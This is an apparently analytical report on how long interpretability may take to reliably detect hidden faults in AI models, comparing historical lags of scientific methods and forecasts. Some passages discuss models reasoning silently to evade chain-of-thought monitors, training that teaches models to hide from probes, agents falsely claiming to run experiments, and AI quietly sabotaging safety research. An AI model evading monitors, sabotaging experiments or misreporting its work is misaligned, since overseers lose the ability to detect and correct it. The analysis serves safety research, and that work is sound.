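Interpretability now serves as supporting evidence in safety decisions. Anthropic regularly uses it in assessments before release, mostly to judge how far to trust the results of behavioural tests. As with the polygraph, this use began before anyone had a good estimate of the error rate, since Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 several months before the AuditBench results came out.

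Probes that detect misuse come close to the next level, a detector with a known miss rate, but only for kinds of dangerous requests and actions that developers already know about. No company has shown that it can detect a model's own hidden faults with a known miss rate.

Assurance is not yet possible. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* argues that the company's assessments and monitoring are enough to make the case that the risk of catastrophic sabotage is very low, but that case combines many kinds of evidence. Anthropic also made it in February 2026, before it learned how badly its pre-release audit had underestimated Mythos 5.

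| Use | Level of reliance | Routine use in consequential decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Judging how far to trust behavioural tests before release | Supporting evidence | 2026, all recent Anthropic system cards (or 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Blocking dangerous requests with probes | Close to a detector with a known miss rate | 2026, Claude and Gemini |
| Detecting a model's own hidden faults | Detector with a known miss rate | None |
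| Ruling out a hidden fault | Assurance | None |

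## How long the methods took, and whether interpretability should be faster or slower

Interpretability cannot yet do what overseers most need, which is to detect a model's own hidden faults with a known miss rate. The older methods give some idea of how long that could take. Their lags ranged from about one year to about fifty, so the average is less useful as a guide than the lag of the method interpretability most resembles.

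### The dates side by side

| Use | First demonstration | Error measured | Routine use in consequential decisions | Years to measured error | Years to routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray crystallography, simple crystals | 1912 | 1913–14 | 1913–14, research only | About 1 | About 1 |
| CT scans | 1971 | 1970s | 1973 | Under 10 | 2 |
| Predicting breast-cancer recurrence | 2002 | 2004 | 2007 | 2 | 5 |
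| Structural MRI | 1973 | 1980s | 1984 | 7 to 16 | 11 |
| fMRI before brain surgery | 1992 | 1996 | 2007 | 4 | 15 |
| Crack inspection of any kind | Early 1920s | 1971 | By the 1940s | About 50 | About 20 |
| Polygraph | 1921 | 2003 | By the 1950s | 82 | About 30 |
| Reading DNA | 1977 | 2013–15 | 2013 | 36 to 38 | 36 |
| X-ray crystallography, proteins | 1958 | 1992 | Mid-1990s | 34 | About 37 |
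| Crack inspection to a stated detection rate | Early 1920s | 1971 | 1974 | About 50 | About 50 |
| fMRI lie detection | 2001 | 2005, laboratory only | None | 4 | 25 so far |
| Interpretability as supporting evidence | 2014 | 2026, planted flaws | 2026 | 12 | 12 |
| Interpretability as a detector of hidden faults | 2014 | 2026, planted flaws only | None | 12 | 12 so far |

Other defensible dates would change some of these lags by 16 years or more, and dating the start of interpretability to 1986 would make it 40 years old instead of 12.

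Ten of the older uses became routine, with a median lag of about 18 years. That figure is too low, because the polygraph and the early crack inspections became routine decades before anyone knew how often they were wrong. The median rises to about 26 years if a method must also have a measured error rate. By this standard, five took 16 years or less and the other five took at least 36, so none took close to the median.

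### What the fast methods had in common

In the fast group, people could usually check a method's answer soon afterwards. A surgeon could look for the tumour that a CT scan had shown, and Genomic Health could test its score on stored tumours. The questions were also fairly simple, such as which side of the brain handles language. Most of the instruments measured something close to what people wanted to know. For example, a CT scan shows a tumour because the tumour absorbs X-rays differently from the tissue around it.

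The slow methods mostly lacked at least one of these advantages. Protein crystallographers had to work out thousands of unknown coordinates from measurements that did not record the phases of the X-rays. DNA sequencing laboratories had no genome with a known sequence to check their results against. Polygraph examiners had to infer lying from physical signs such as sweating.

Crack inspection fits this pattern less well. In the 1920s, engineers could already have cut parts open and counted the cracks that inspection had missed, but they did not publish a proper detection curve until 1971, two years after a missed crack brought down an F-111. Measuring an error rate therefore takes someone who wants it enough to pay for the work, as well as a way to get the right answers.

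The most convincing comparisons are within a single field, because the instrument stays the same. Researchers used X-rays to find the structure of salt in about a year, but proteins took decades. fMRI became a routine way to map language before surgery but has never become a dependable lie detector. Still, it is easy to find a pattern in eleven cases after looking at them all, so larger samples are worth checking.

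### Lags in medicine and energy

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), by Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis, John Ioannidis and colleagues, follows 101 articles in which researchers clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. The articles appeared in six major basic science journals from 1979 to 1983. By October 2002, 27 of them had led to a published randomised trial, and 19 had led to one with favourable results. Five had led to treatments or preventive measures licensed for clinical use, only one of which doctors used extensively.

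A 2008 study took 32 medical treatments, each called effective in a paper with at least 1,000 citations, and traced them back to their first descriptions. Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* reports that the median lag between first description and highly cited paper was 24 years, and that the middle half of the lags ran from 14 to 44 years. Treatments that later research contradicted or found to be weaker had a median lag of 44 years, compared with 17 for the rest. Vitamin E, for example, had been available for decades before studies in the 1990s credited it with implausibly large benefits. Some of the longest lags therefore don't show how long it took to develop a dependable treatment. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008) adds that choosing treatments by citation count favours those for common diseases and misses successes such as bone marrow transplants.

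People often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach patients. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such lags and found that few were comparable. Three sources reached the figure of 17 years by measuring different parts of the process. One of them added averages from separate studies, and the spread in just one of those studies could raise its total to 23 years. Morris and colleagues suspect that the agreement is partly an artefact, because records run out and researchers can't trace the longest lags. Lidocaine, one of their examples, became routine too early, as the polygraph did. Doctors widely used it as a preventive drug after heart attacks for 25 years without evidence that it worked.

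Energy technologies took similar lengths of time. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) timed 13 technologies from invention until they reached 20% of their peak use. The median was 32 years, ranging from 20 for the flat-screen LCD television to 69 for the car. The median was 27 years for products that replaced an existing one, 35.5 for entirely new kinds of product, and 43 for ways of generating electricity. Gross and colleagues think replacements tend to spread faster because they don't need new infrastructure or institutions.

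These medians are broadly similar to the 26 years for the older methods, which is mildly reassuring. But people can buy a television without knowing its miss rate, so the energy figures are better evidence of how long adoption takes than of how long it takes to make something reliable. They also don't show whether ground truth speeds things up.

The history of medical research gives some evidence that simple targets are faster. In *Materializing research promises* (2004), Ioannidis suggests that many of the 101 promises may have failed because researchers in the 1980s studied one or a few biological pathways at a time, while most common diseases involve dozens or hundreds of genes. Interpretability researchers could be making the same mistake when they look for a single feature or circuit for deception.

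### The methods that never matured

The two medical studies differ so much because of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from successes. A study that starts with successful treatments can calculate a lag for each one. But 96 of the 101 promises had no lag to calculate, because they were still unlicensed after about twenty years. The successes show how long a treatment takes if it works, but an overseer also needs to know how likely a method is to work.

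Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failed technologies, partly because good data on them were hard to find. Their sample includes one unfinished case, LED lights, which had been around for 24 years by 2016 but made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes, well short of the threshold. The 24 years is therefore a minimum, but they calculated the median as if LEDs had already reached the threshold. Leaving LEDs out raises the median from 32 years to about 36.

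The lag table has the same problem, because its median of about 18 years covers only the ten older uses that became routine. Adding fMRI lie detection, the Duke cancer signatures and candidate-gene tests for depression, none of which became dependable, would raise the median to between 25 and 30 years. With eight more failures, the median method would be one that never matured. There have surely been more than eight other scientific methods that failed and were forgotten, though nobody has a list of them.

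Interpretability, however, should have a better chance of success than the 101 promises, which had a 5% success rate. Those were early laboratory findings, and most never reached a trial, whereas AI companies already use interpretability on the models they release. The medical discoveries with an industry author also moved into clinical trials about eight times faster than those without, although the uncertainty range is wide (three to 19 times). Interpretability should benefit from industry involvement too, because the companies that build the leading AI models employ some of the main interpretability teams. Part of the medical advantage, though, may be that companies picked the better ideas.

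### Should networks be easier than biology?

The linguist and AI researcher Christopher Potts thinks neural networks should be a good deal easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built (*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, 2025). He notes that biologists have not given up, even though their problem is harder.

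Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* makes a similar case. Biologists work with imperfect and indirect measurements, while AI researchers can read every part of a network and repeat an experiment as often as they can pay for the computing. Goodfire also guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time in 2025, so the field might speed up a lot if it grew. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has an interest in optimism, but it is right about access. Brain-imaging researchers can't record every neuron, and cancer researchers needed twelve years to find out which patients could skip chemotherapy. An interpretability researcher can change one feature and see the effect the same afternoon.

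The argument has two problems. First, people designed the training process but not the mechanisms it produced, so it helps less than it seems to that networks are man-made. Second, complete access solves only the problem of measurement. Geneticists can now read nearly every base of a patient's DNA, but they still can't tell from it whether she will become depressed. Networks could well be easier to understand than living things and still take decades, because biology has taken much longer than that.

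Potts also points out to sceptics that people once dismissed number theory and neural networks as irrelevant. This is a fair warning against writing off a field, but he chose two fields that later proved useful, so they do not show how often dismissed fields succeed. Potts is more cautious about safety, where he concedes that he has no success story. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial behavioural testing in the near term. He would invest in interpretability for the longer term, when he expects those tests to start failing.

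### How much of the research AI agents can do

The researchers who developed the older methods had no AI to do the research for them, which is probably the best reason to expect interpretability to develop faster. In 2026, several groups measured how much interpretability research AI agents can already do.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested language model agents on 84 small networks with known workings, which other researchers had derived from short programs for tasks such as counting and sorting. The agent was told which components mattered and had to work out what each one did. The best model chose the correct role from five options for 79% of the components, and another model correctly described the overall task for 83% of the networks. The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses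 but had trouble testing them. Only 52% of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code finished without an error, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The circuits averaged only about two components each.

Agents can search much larger systems too. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on searching the 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder for the one that best matched a concept, such as text in Portuguese. The agents wrote their own test sentences and checked which features became active. The best agent's features distinguished the right texts from similar ones almost as well as features chosen by experts, with an AUC of about 0.96 compared with 0.99. But the best agent's features were much worse at steering what the model wrote, scoring 31 on a 100-point scale compared with 58 for the experts' features. A feature that responds to Portuguese will not necessarily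 make a model write it, and agents often misread their own measurements. But generally more capable models did better, so later ones will probably narrow the gap.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious system, which is built to run a whole research project. People set the aim and the criteria for success, and AI agents then propose hypotheses, run experiments, check the results and revise. In one project, the agents studied how a language model keeps the facts separate from what someone else believes. Switching off one component reduced the model's accuracy about the other person's belief from 86% to 34%, while switching off three others mainly reduced its accuracy about the facts. This is real interpretability research, although the model had only about a billion parameters.

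Agents are harder to score on networks that nobody fully understands. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent six circuits that human researchers had already explained. Its answers looked competitive with the experts', but the model behind it had apparently memorised at least one of the published results. The experts weren't always right either, so when the agent disagreed with them, the score alone couldn't show who was wrong. For example, they had described one component as attending to the previous word, but in a wider test it attended most to that word only 42% of the time.

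Agents could produce explanations much faster than anyone can check them. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that agents have claimed to run experiments when their code shows they did not. It argues that automation will not advance the field unless evaluation is at least partly automated too. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* is more hopeful, but only about interpretability problems with well-specified objectives, where software can check some kinds of progress. Agents do very well on some of these problems. Anthropic reports that, on a task with a clear score, automated researchers' method for training out common faults outperformed ideas from experienced researchers.

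*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that on tasks with no such score, agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. The Duke signatures show how this can happen with human researchers, and agents could publish faster than that group did.

How much time agents save also depends on which part of the work they speed up. In the sample from Gross and colleagues, the periods before and after a product reached the market each had a median length of 18 years. If AI made the first period ten times faster and did not change the second, a 36-year wait would fall to about 20. For interpretability, the slow part is measuring how often a new tool misses real faults, which agents have not yet shown they can do. Adoption is probably faster, because a company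 can use the tool on its own models within months.

### Reasons to expect a longer wait

AI models change every few months, whereas salt has the same structure now as it had in 1912. A sparse autoencoder or probe trained on one model generally has to be retrained for the next. The same training method can be used again, and agents could do much of the work. But the miss rate measured on the old model may not apply to the new one, which could represent the same fault differently or have faults that the old one lacked. Aircraft engineers would have had a similar problem if manufacturers had switched to a new metal every year.

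The object of study may also respond to being measured. Volunteers learned to beat one fMRI test with tiny finger and toe movements. A single reading of a model's activations is safer, because copying them doesn't change them. But if developers retrain a model whenever a probe detects a fault, training rewards anything that stops the detection, whether that removes the fault or only hides it. Developers could keep some detectors out of training, but they would have to keep doing this under commercial pressure. Even using a probe to choose which of several models to release gives some advantage to models that evade it.

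The biggest obstacle is probably the lack of ground truth for faults that arise naturally, and neither money nor urgency would remove it quickly. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* discusses how an emergency might cut the lag between research and application from 17 years to 17 months. A frightening AI incident could have a similar effect on budgets and regulators. But interpretability researchers would still have no way to count the hidden motives their tools missed, whereas vaccine researchers could count who fell ill.

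Interpretability therefore resembles the fast methods for some uses and the slow ones for others. Probes for known kinds of misuse could have dependable error rates within a few years, because developers can write the test cases themselves. Detecting a hidden motive is much more like detecting lies with fMRI, which is still unreliable after 25 years.

Real incidents could improve the odds that interpretability will be ready in time. Claude Mythos 5's recklessness, for example, was a fault that nobody had planted. If developers preserved every such model, with records of what it did, they could test new tools on it without telling the testers what was wrong. The archive would grow slowly, though, because developers have only a handful of well-documented incidents so far.

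## When oversight will need interpretability

Overseers will need interpretability once a safety decision depends on something they can't learn by other methods. This will happen at different times for different decisions. Models' written reasoning is already becoming less informative, which makes supporting evidence from activations more valuable. When AI does much of the research behind the next models, developers will want a detector of hidden faults whose miss rate is known. If AI outperforms human experts at most kinds of work, developers may need assurance that the worst faults are absent.

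### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

Leading models usually work through a hard problem in writing before they answer. Developers call this text the chain of thought, and another AI can read it for signs that the model is about to do something harmful. Reading the chain of thought became OpenAI's main way of checking how its models behave in situations unlike their training, as its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains in *An Alien Mind*. The company rewards a model for the results of its reasoning and tries not to judge the reasoning itself, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. OpenAI also hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, mainly to avoid later pressure to clean it up.

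Chain-of-thought monitoring fails if the model does its important thinking without writing it down. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in it but warned that it might be fragile. The evidence was still encouraging in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) reported that models were poor at controlling what they wrote while reasoning.

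By December the UK AI Security Institute had more worrying results from tests of how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). For the models tested earlier, the figure was at most about six minutes.

The 40 minutes is an estimate of the problem's difficulty, not the time the model took. Competition mathematics may also be a poor guide to other kinds of thinking. But deciding to behave well because a situation looks like a test probably takes much less thought than a 40-minute problem, so a model could plausibly do it without leaving a trace in the text.

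An OpenAI study by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues helps to explain the change. One of its main variables is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position i. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8. If it gives them all 1/4, its perplexity is 4, which is better.

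OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, are better at reasoning without writing the steps down. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects more evidence of the link to perplexity and mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a "looped" network. A looped network passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before it writes each token.

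Lowering perplexity is more or less the purpose of pretraining, so developers can't remove the cause of this problem without giving up much of what makes each new model better.

Wang's team also found that later stages of training can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. The institute saw a similar improvement when it told models to leave something out, although they still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. The OpenAI study calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, since a model that could reason silently might still write everything down. It still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

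Pachocki adds that agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to avoid supervising the reasoning too.

AISI had expected some of this in May 2026, when it drew on 25 expert interviews for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), a report on how oversight could get worse. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

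### Can training make the reasoning informative again?

The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. They define "informative" using mutual information, which is the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output:

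I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

H measures uncertainty in bits. If a model accepts half of all requests and refuses the rest, there is one bit of uncertainty about its decision. If someone who reads the reasoning can predict the decision 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplies about 0.53 bits.

The method needs no monitor during training, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. Bakker and Anwar's team tried it on three test models whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to monitor, and monitoring improved for all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been altered in this way.

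This is encouraging, but a model's reasoning can predict its action without revealing its motive. For example, a model could write "I will approve this code" and then approve it because it had noticed a security hole it could use. It is also unclear whether the method would work as well on models that can do most of a task without writing out their reasoning.

### When AI does much of the AI research

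In August 2026 METR staff began eleven weeks of work at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

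The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

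METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the causes simply add up, Anthropic's models would have improved at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but some researchers saw signs that it soon might. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

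Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on some of them.

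Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. METR separately reviewed the company's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

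Declaring this early is sensible, because a warning is most useful before the danger arrives. It also means developers will need a reliable detector soon. An AI agent that writes training code and runs experiments has many chances to influence the next model, and people can't read everything it does. If it deliberately weakened a safety experiment, the result might look like an ordinary mistake. Developers will have to decide how much of this work to leave unsupervised.

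### Forecasts of AI that outperforms experts

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He forecast that a reliable interpretability tool would take five to ten years, which meant 2030 to 2035. On these dates, overseers would be without the tool for three to nine years after such AI arrives.

The early end of Amodei's range for AI now looks a little too soon, at least for AI research, because METR found that AI could not yet do the most important parts of that research on its own. But he gave it as the earliest plausible date, so this is only weak evidence against his forecast.

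Larger groups of experts have given much later dates. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060. When Grace's team asked instead when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The questions differ, but a 69-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a stable forecast.

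The survey is also old by the standards of AI. Suppose someone in 2025 thought expert-level AI was ten years away at the pace of that time. If the pace has since doubled and stays there, the wait falls to five years. If it has risen to only 1.4 times the 2025 pace, the wait falls to about seven. Further acceleration would shorten both estimates, and a bottleneck could lengthen them.

Pachocki gives no date, but he expects capability to jump at least as much in the next few years as it has since 2023, with AI increasingly driving its own development. He also points out that AI can become very useful or very dangerous without surpassing people at everything. A model that is superhuman at hacking is a serious risk even if it is mediocre at other tasks. Overseers could therefore need assurance about some models well before any of the forecasts for "every task" come true.

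### How far can developers move these dates?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow down slightly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes rules for all the leading American developers. The table lists these delays alongside the leads that might make a longer delay possible.

| Delay or lead | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Voluntary experiment |
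| Delay to pretraining Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Under way, until January 2027 |
| Wait that Amodei wants the law to require | Perhaps 60 to 90 days per model | Proposal |
| US lead over Chinese models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Amodei's estimate in 2026 |
| Lead that export controls could secure | 1 to 2 years | Amodei's estimate in 2025 |

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that those six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' training continue.

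The 14-day wait has drawn harsher criticism. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85. Even over six generations of models, the waits would add up to only 84 days. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the waits are also much shorter than the legal minimum Amodei proposes.

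Short waits could still help, mostly by giving researchers time to apply existing tools. An extra 60 to 90 days could let Anthropic finish its interpretability work on a new model before release. The 14-day rule covers only research on capabilities, so safety researchers could presumably use the new model first. But 14 days is too short to invent a reliable detector of hidden motives and measure its miss rate, and 90 days probably is too.

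Reassigning researchers could matter more than delaying AI development. A comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) notes that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If some of them work on interpretability, the benefit will outlast the pause.

A delay long enough for new research would have to come from a lead over competitors or an agreement with them. In 2025 Amodei argued that strict controls on AI chip exports to China could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to make interpretability more reliable. He later estimated that the lead is usually no more than 6 to 12 months. Using all of it would let China catch up, which Amodei wants to prevent, so the usable part is even shorter.

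Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. He wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate one, and to resume as slowly as they safely can if China refuses. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and believes AI can be built safely.

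The key question is how long it will take to learn to align and check very capable models. If it takes a year or two, a modest slowdown by a few American companies might be enough. Lifland does not think it will happen that quickly, even with AI speeding up safety research. The history of older methods supports his view in the case of interpretability, since measuring how often a difficult method failed more often took decades than years.

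Pachocki's view is somewhere in between. He writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. If companies returned to the pace of early 2025, progress that takes two years at twice that pace would take four.

### Could oversight rely on other methods?

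Methods other than interpretability could also replace written reasoning in oversight. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes combining ordinary computer and network security with AI monitors that review what an agent does. These monitors don't have to trust the agent's explanation. In the Claude Mythos 5 incident, hiding the written reasoning from the monitor made it flag far more of the model's actions. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

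Access limits depend even less on understanding a model's internal reasoning. If an agent has no password for the servers that hold its weights, whether it would try to copy them doesn't much matter. Behavioural tests can also improve, for example by looking more like real work.

These methods work best when the harm is easy to recognise, such as deleting files or contacting a forbidden server, and less well when a harmful action looks like ordinary work. A monitor might see every step of an AI agent's safety experiment and still not notice that the agent had chosen an easy test to make a dangerous model look safe. People could repeat the most important experiments themselves, but this gets harder as the research speeds up and moves beyond what they can do unaided.

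Pachocki thinks developers can use both approaches. He hopes to train monitors that read a model's activations as well as its written reasoning, and he expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how far developers can trust their monitoring. That would give companies a commercial reason to improve interpretability, because they may not be able to use a model for their most valuable work if they can't monitor it.

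## Estimating the chance that interpretability is ready in time

Few people have published dated forecasts for interpretability, and most of the dates have not arrived. An estimate based on the lags of older methods gives roughly a one-in-five chance that a detector of hidden faults will have a known miss rate by the time developers need it, and a much lower chance that interpretability will be able to give assurance. These figures are illustrative, because reasonable changes to the assumptions can halve or double them.

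### Published forecasts

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that, on the field's current trajectory, he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He meant a check-up that would probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic had the more ambitious goal of getting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

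Amodei's bet is still open because its ten years run until 2035. The 2027 goal looks out of reach. Even on a generous reading of that deadline, Anthropic has only thirteen months left, and AI agents using one of its newest tools found a planted motive in at most 15% of audits.

Neel Nanda was much less optimistic in 2025. He did not expect interpretability or behavioural tests to give highly reliable protection against superintelligent AI without a major breakthrough. In an interview with Wiblin that July, he said that finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would still be incredibly helpful. He had once seen a low chance that the field would be an incredibly big deal, and now saw a high chance that it would be a medium one. Wiblin's introduction suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be enough to get by, if developers combine interpretability with other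 methods. That would still miss about a fifth of the concepts.

Nanda's forecast has held up so far, but a forecast that something won't happen could easily last a year and a half even if it later proved wrong. He also excluded research by large numbers of very capable AIs, because he did not feel he could predict what they would achieve.

AI researchers in general were pessimistic too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked 912 of them whether users in 2028 would be able to know an AI system's true reasons for a choice. The median answer was "unlikely" (a 10% to 40% chance), and only 20% of respondents thought it more likely than not. The survey's organisers warn that AI experts have no special skill at forecasting. They mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of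 magnitude depending on how researchers asked the question. But nothing since 2023 makes the median answer look badly wrong.

Goodfire founder Eric Ho makes the boldest forecast, predicting in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that people will fully decode neural networks by 2028. This is very unlikely, given that Ho sells interpretability tools and researchers have needed several attempts to explain even tiny networks.

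A prediction market provides a little more evidence. In December 2022, Nanda published a list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) resolved at 14%, the share of problems listed as having any existing work by the start of 2025. That is 28 problems, up from 12 when the market opened in July 2023. At that rate, researchers would need more than 15 years just to start on the rest. However, the count probably missed some work, and the field has grown since.

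Eliezer Yudkowsky created a larger play-money market, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful...*, which has 799 traders. They put the chance at 20% that someone will find a pattern inside a language model that would have been new to the AI researchers and cognitive scientists of 2006. As an example of what would not count, Yudkowsky cites a paper whose researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Programmers could already store a fact like that decades ago.

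The Eiffel Tower result also shows why such questions are hard to settle. Nanda told Wiblin that the edit may have drowned out the old fact instead of replacing it. If someone mentions the tower to an edited model and then asks where Barack Obama was born, it can answer "Rome". Researchers may think they understand a pattern and later find they don't, and in this market Yudkowsky alone decides what counts.

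*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, gives 2035 as the year when interpretability starts to clearly outperform the observation of behaviour. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, describes it as a proposal (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), so it is not a forecast either, and it involves an agreement between the US and China to slow AI down. Even with that slowdown, 2035 seems late. Only half of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2033, and AI that can replace so many workers should be able to speed up interpretability research sooner.

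### From lags to a probability

Someone who wants a number has to turn the lags into a probability. Let S(t) be the share of methods that are still immature t years after their first demonstration. "Mature" here means that people use the method routinely and know its error rate. If a method is still immature at age a, the chance that it matures by age d is

1 − S(d) / S(a)

Suppose that out of 100 methods, 98 are still immature after six years and 90 after ten. Eight of the 98 matured in between, so a method that is immature at six years has about an 8% chance of maturing by ten. Dividing by S(a) excludes the methods that matured early, since interpretability can no longer be one of them.

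The next step is to choose a curve for S(t). A lognormal curve is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the time instead of adding to it, which suits lags that range from one year to several decades:

S(t) = 1 − Φ[(ln t − ln M) / s]

M is the median lag, s is the spread, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If M is 25 years and s is 0.7, about two-thirds of methods take between 12 and 50 years.

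Suppose interpretability's clock started at the end of 2020, the year of Olah's Circuits programme. It is then six years old at the end of 2026 and ten at the end of 2030. The curve gives S(6) = 0.979 and S(10) = 0.905, so the chance of maturing by the end of 2030 is

1 − 0.905 / 0.979 ≈ 8%

If AI makes the research five times faster from 2027, the four years to the end of 2030 count as twenty years of research. Interpretability then reaches a research age of 26, where S is 0.478, and the chance rises to about 51%.

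### Why Laplace's rule gives 4/11

A forecaster who knew nothing about older methods might use Laplace's rule, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. It treats each year as a separate trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and assumes at the start that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Averaging over those values, the chance of n failures in a row is

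S(n) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 1)

After six years without success, the chance of success within the next four is

1 − (1/11) / (1/7) = 4/11

or about 36%, more than four times the lognormal answer. The formula is the same in both cases, and only the curve is different.

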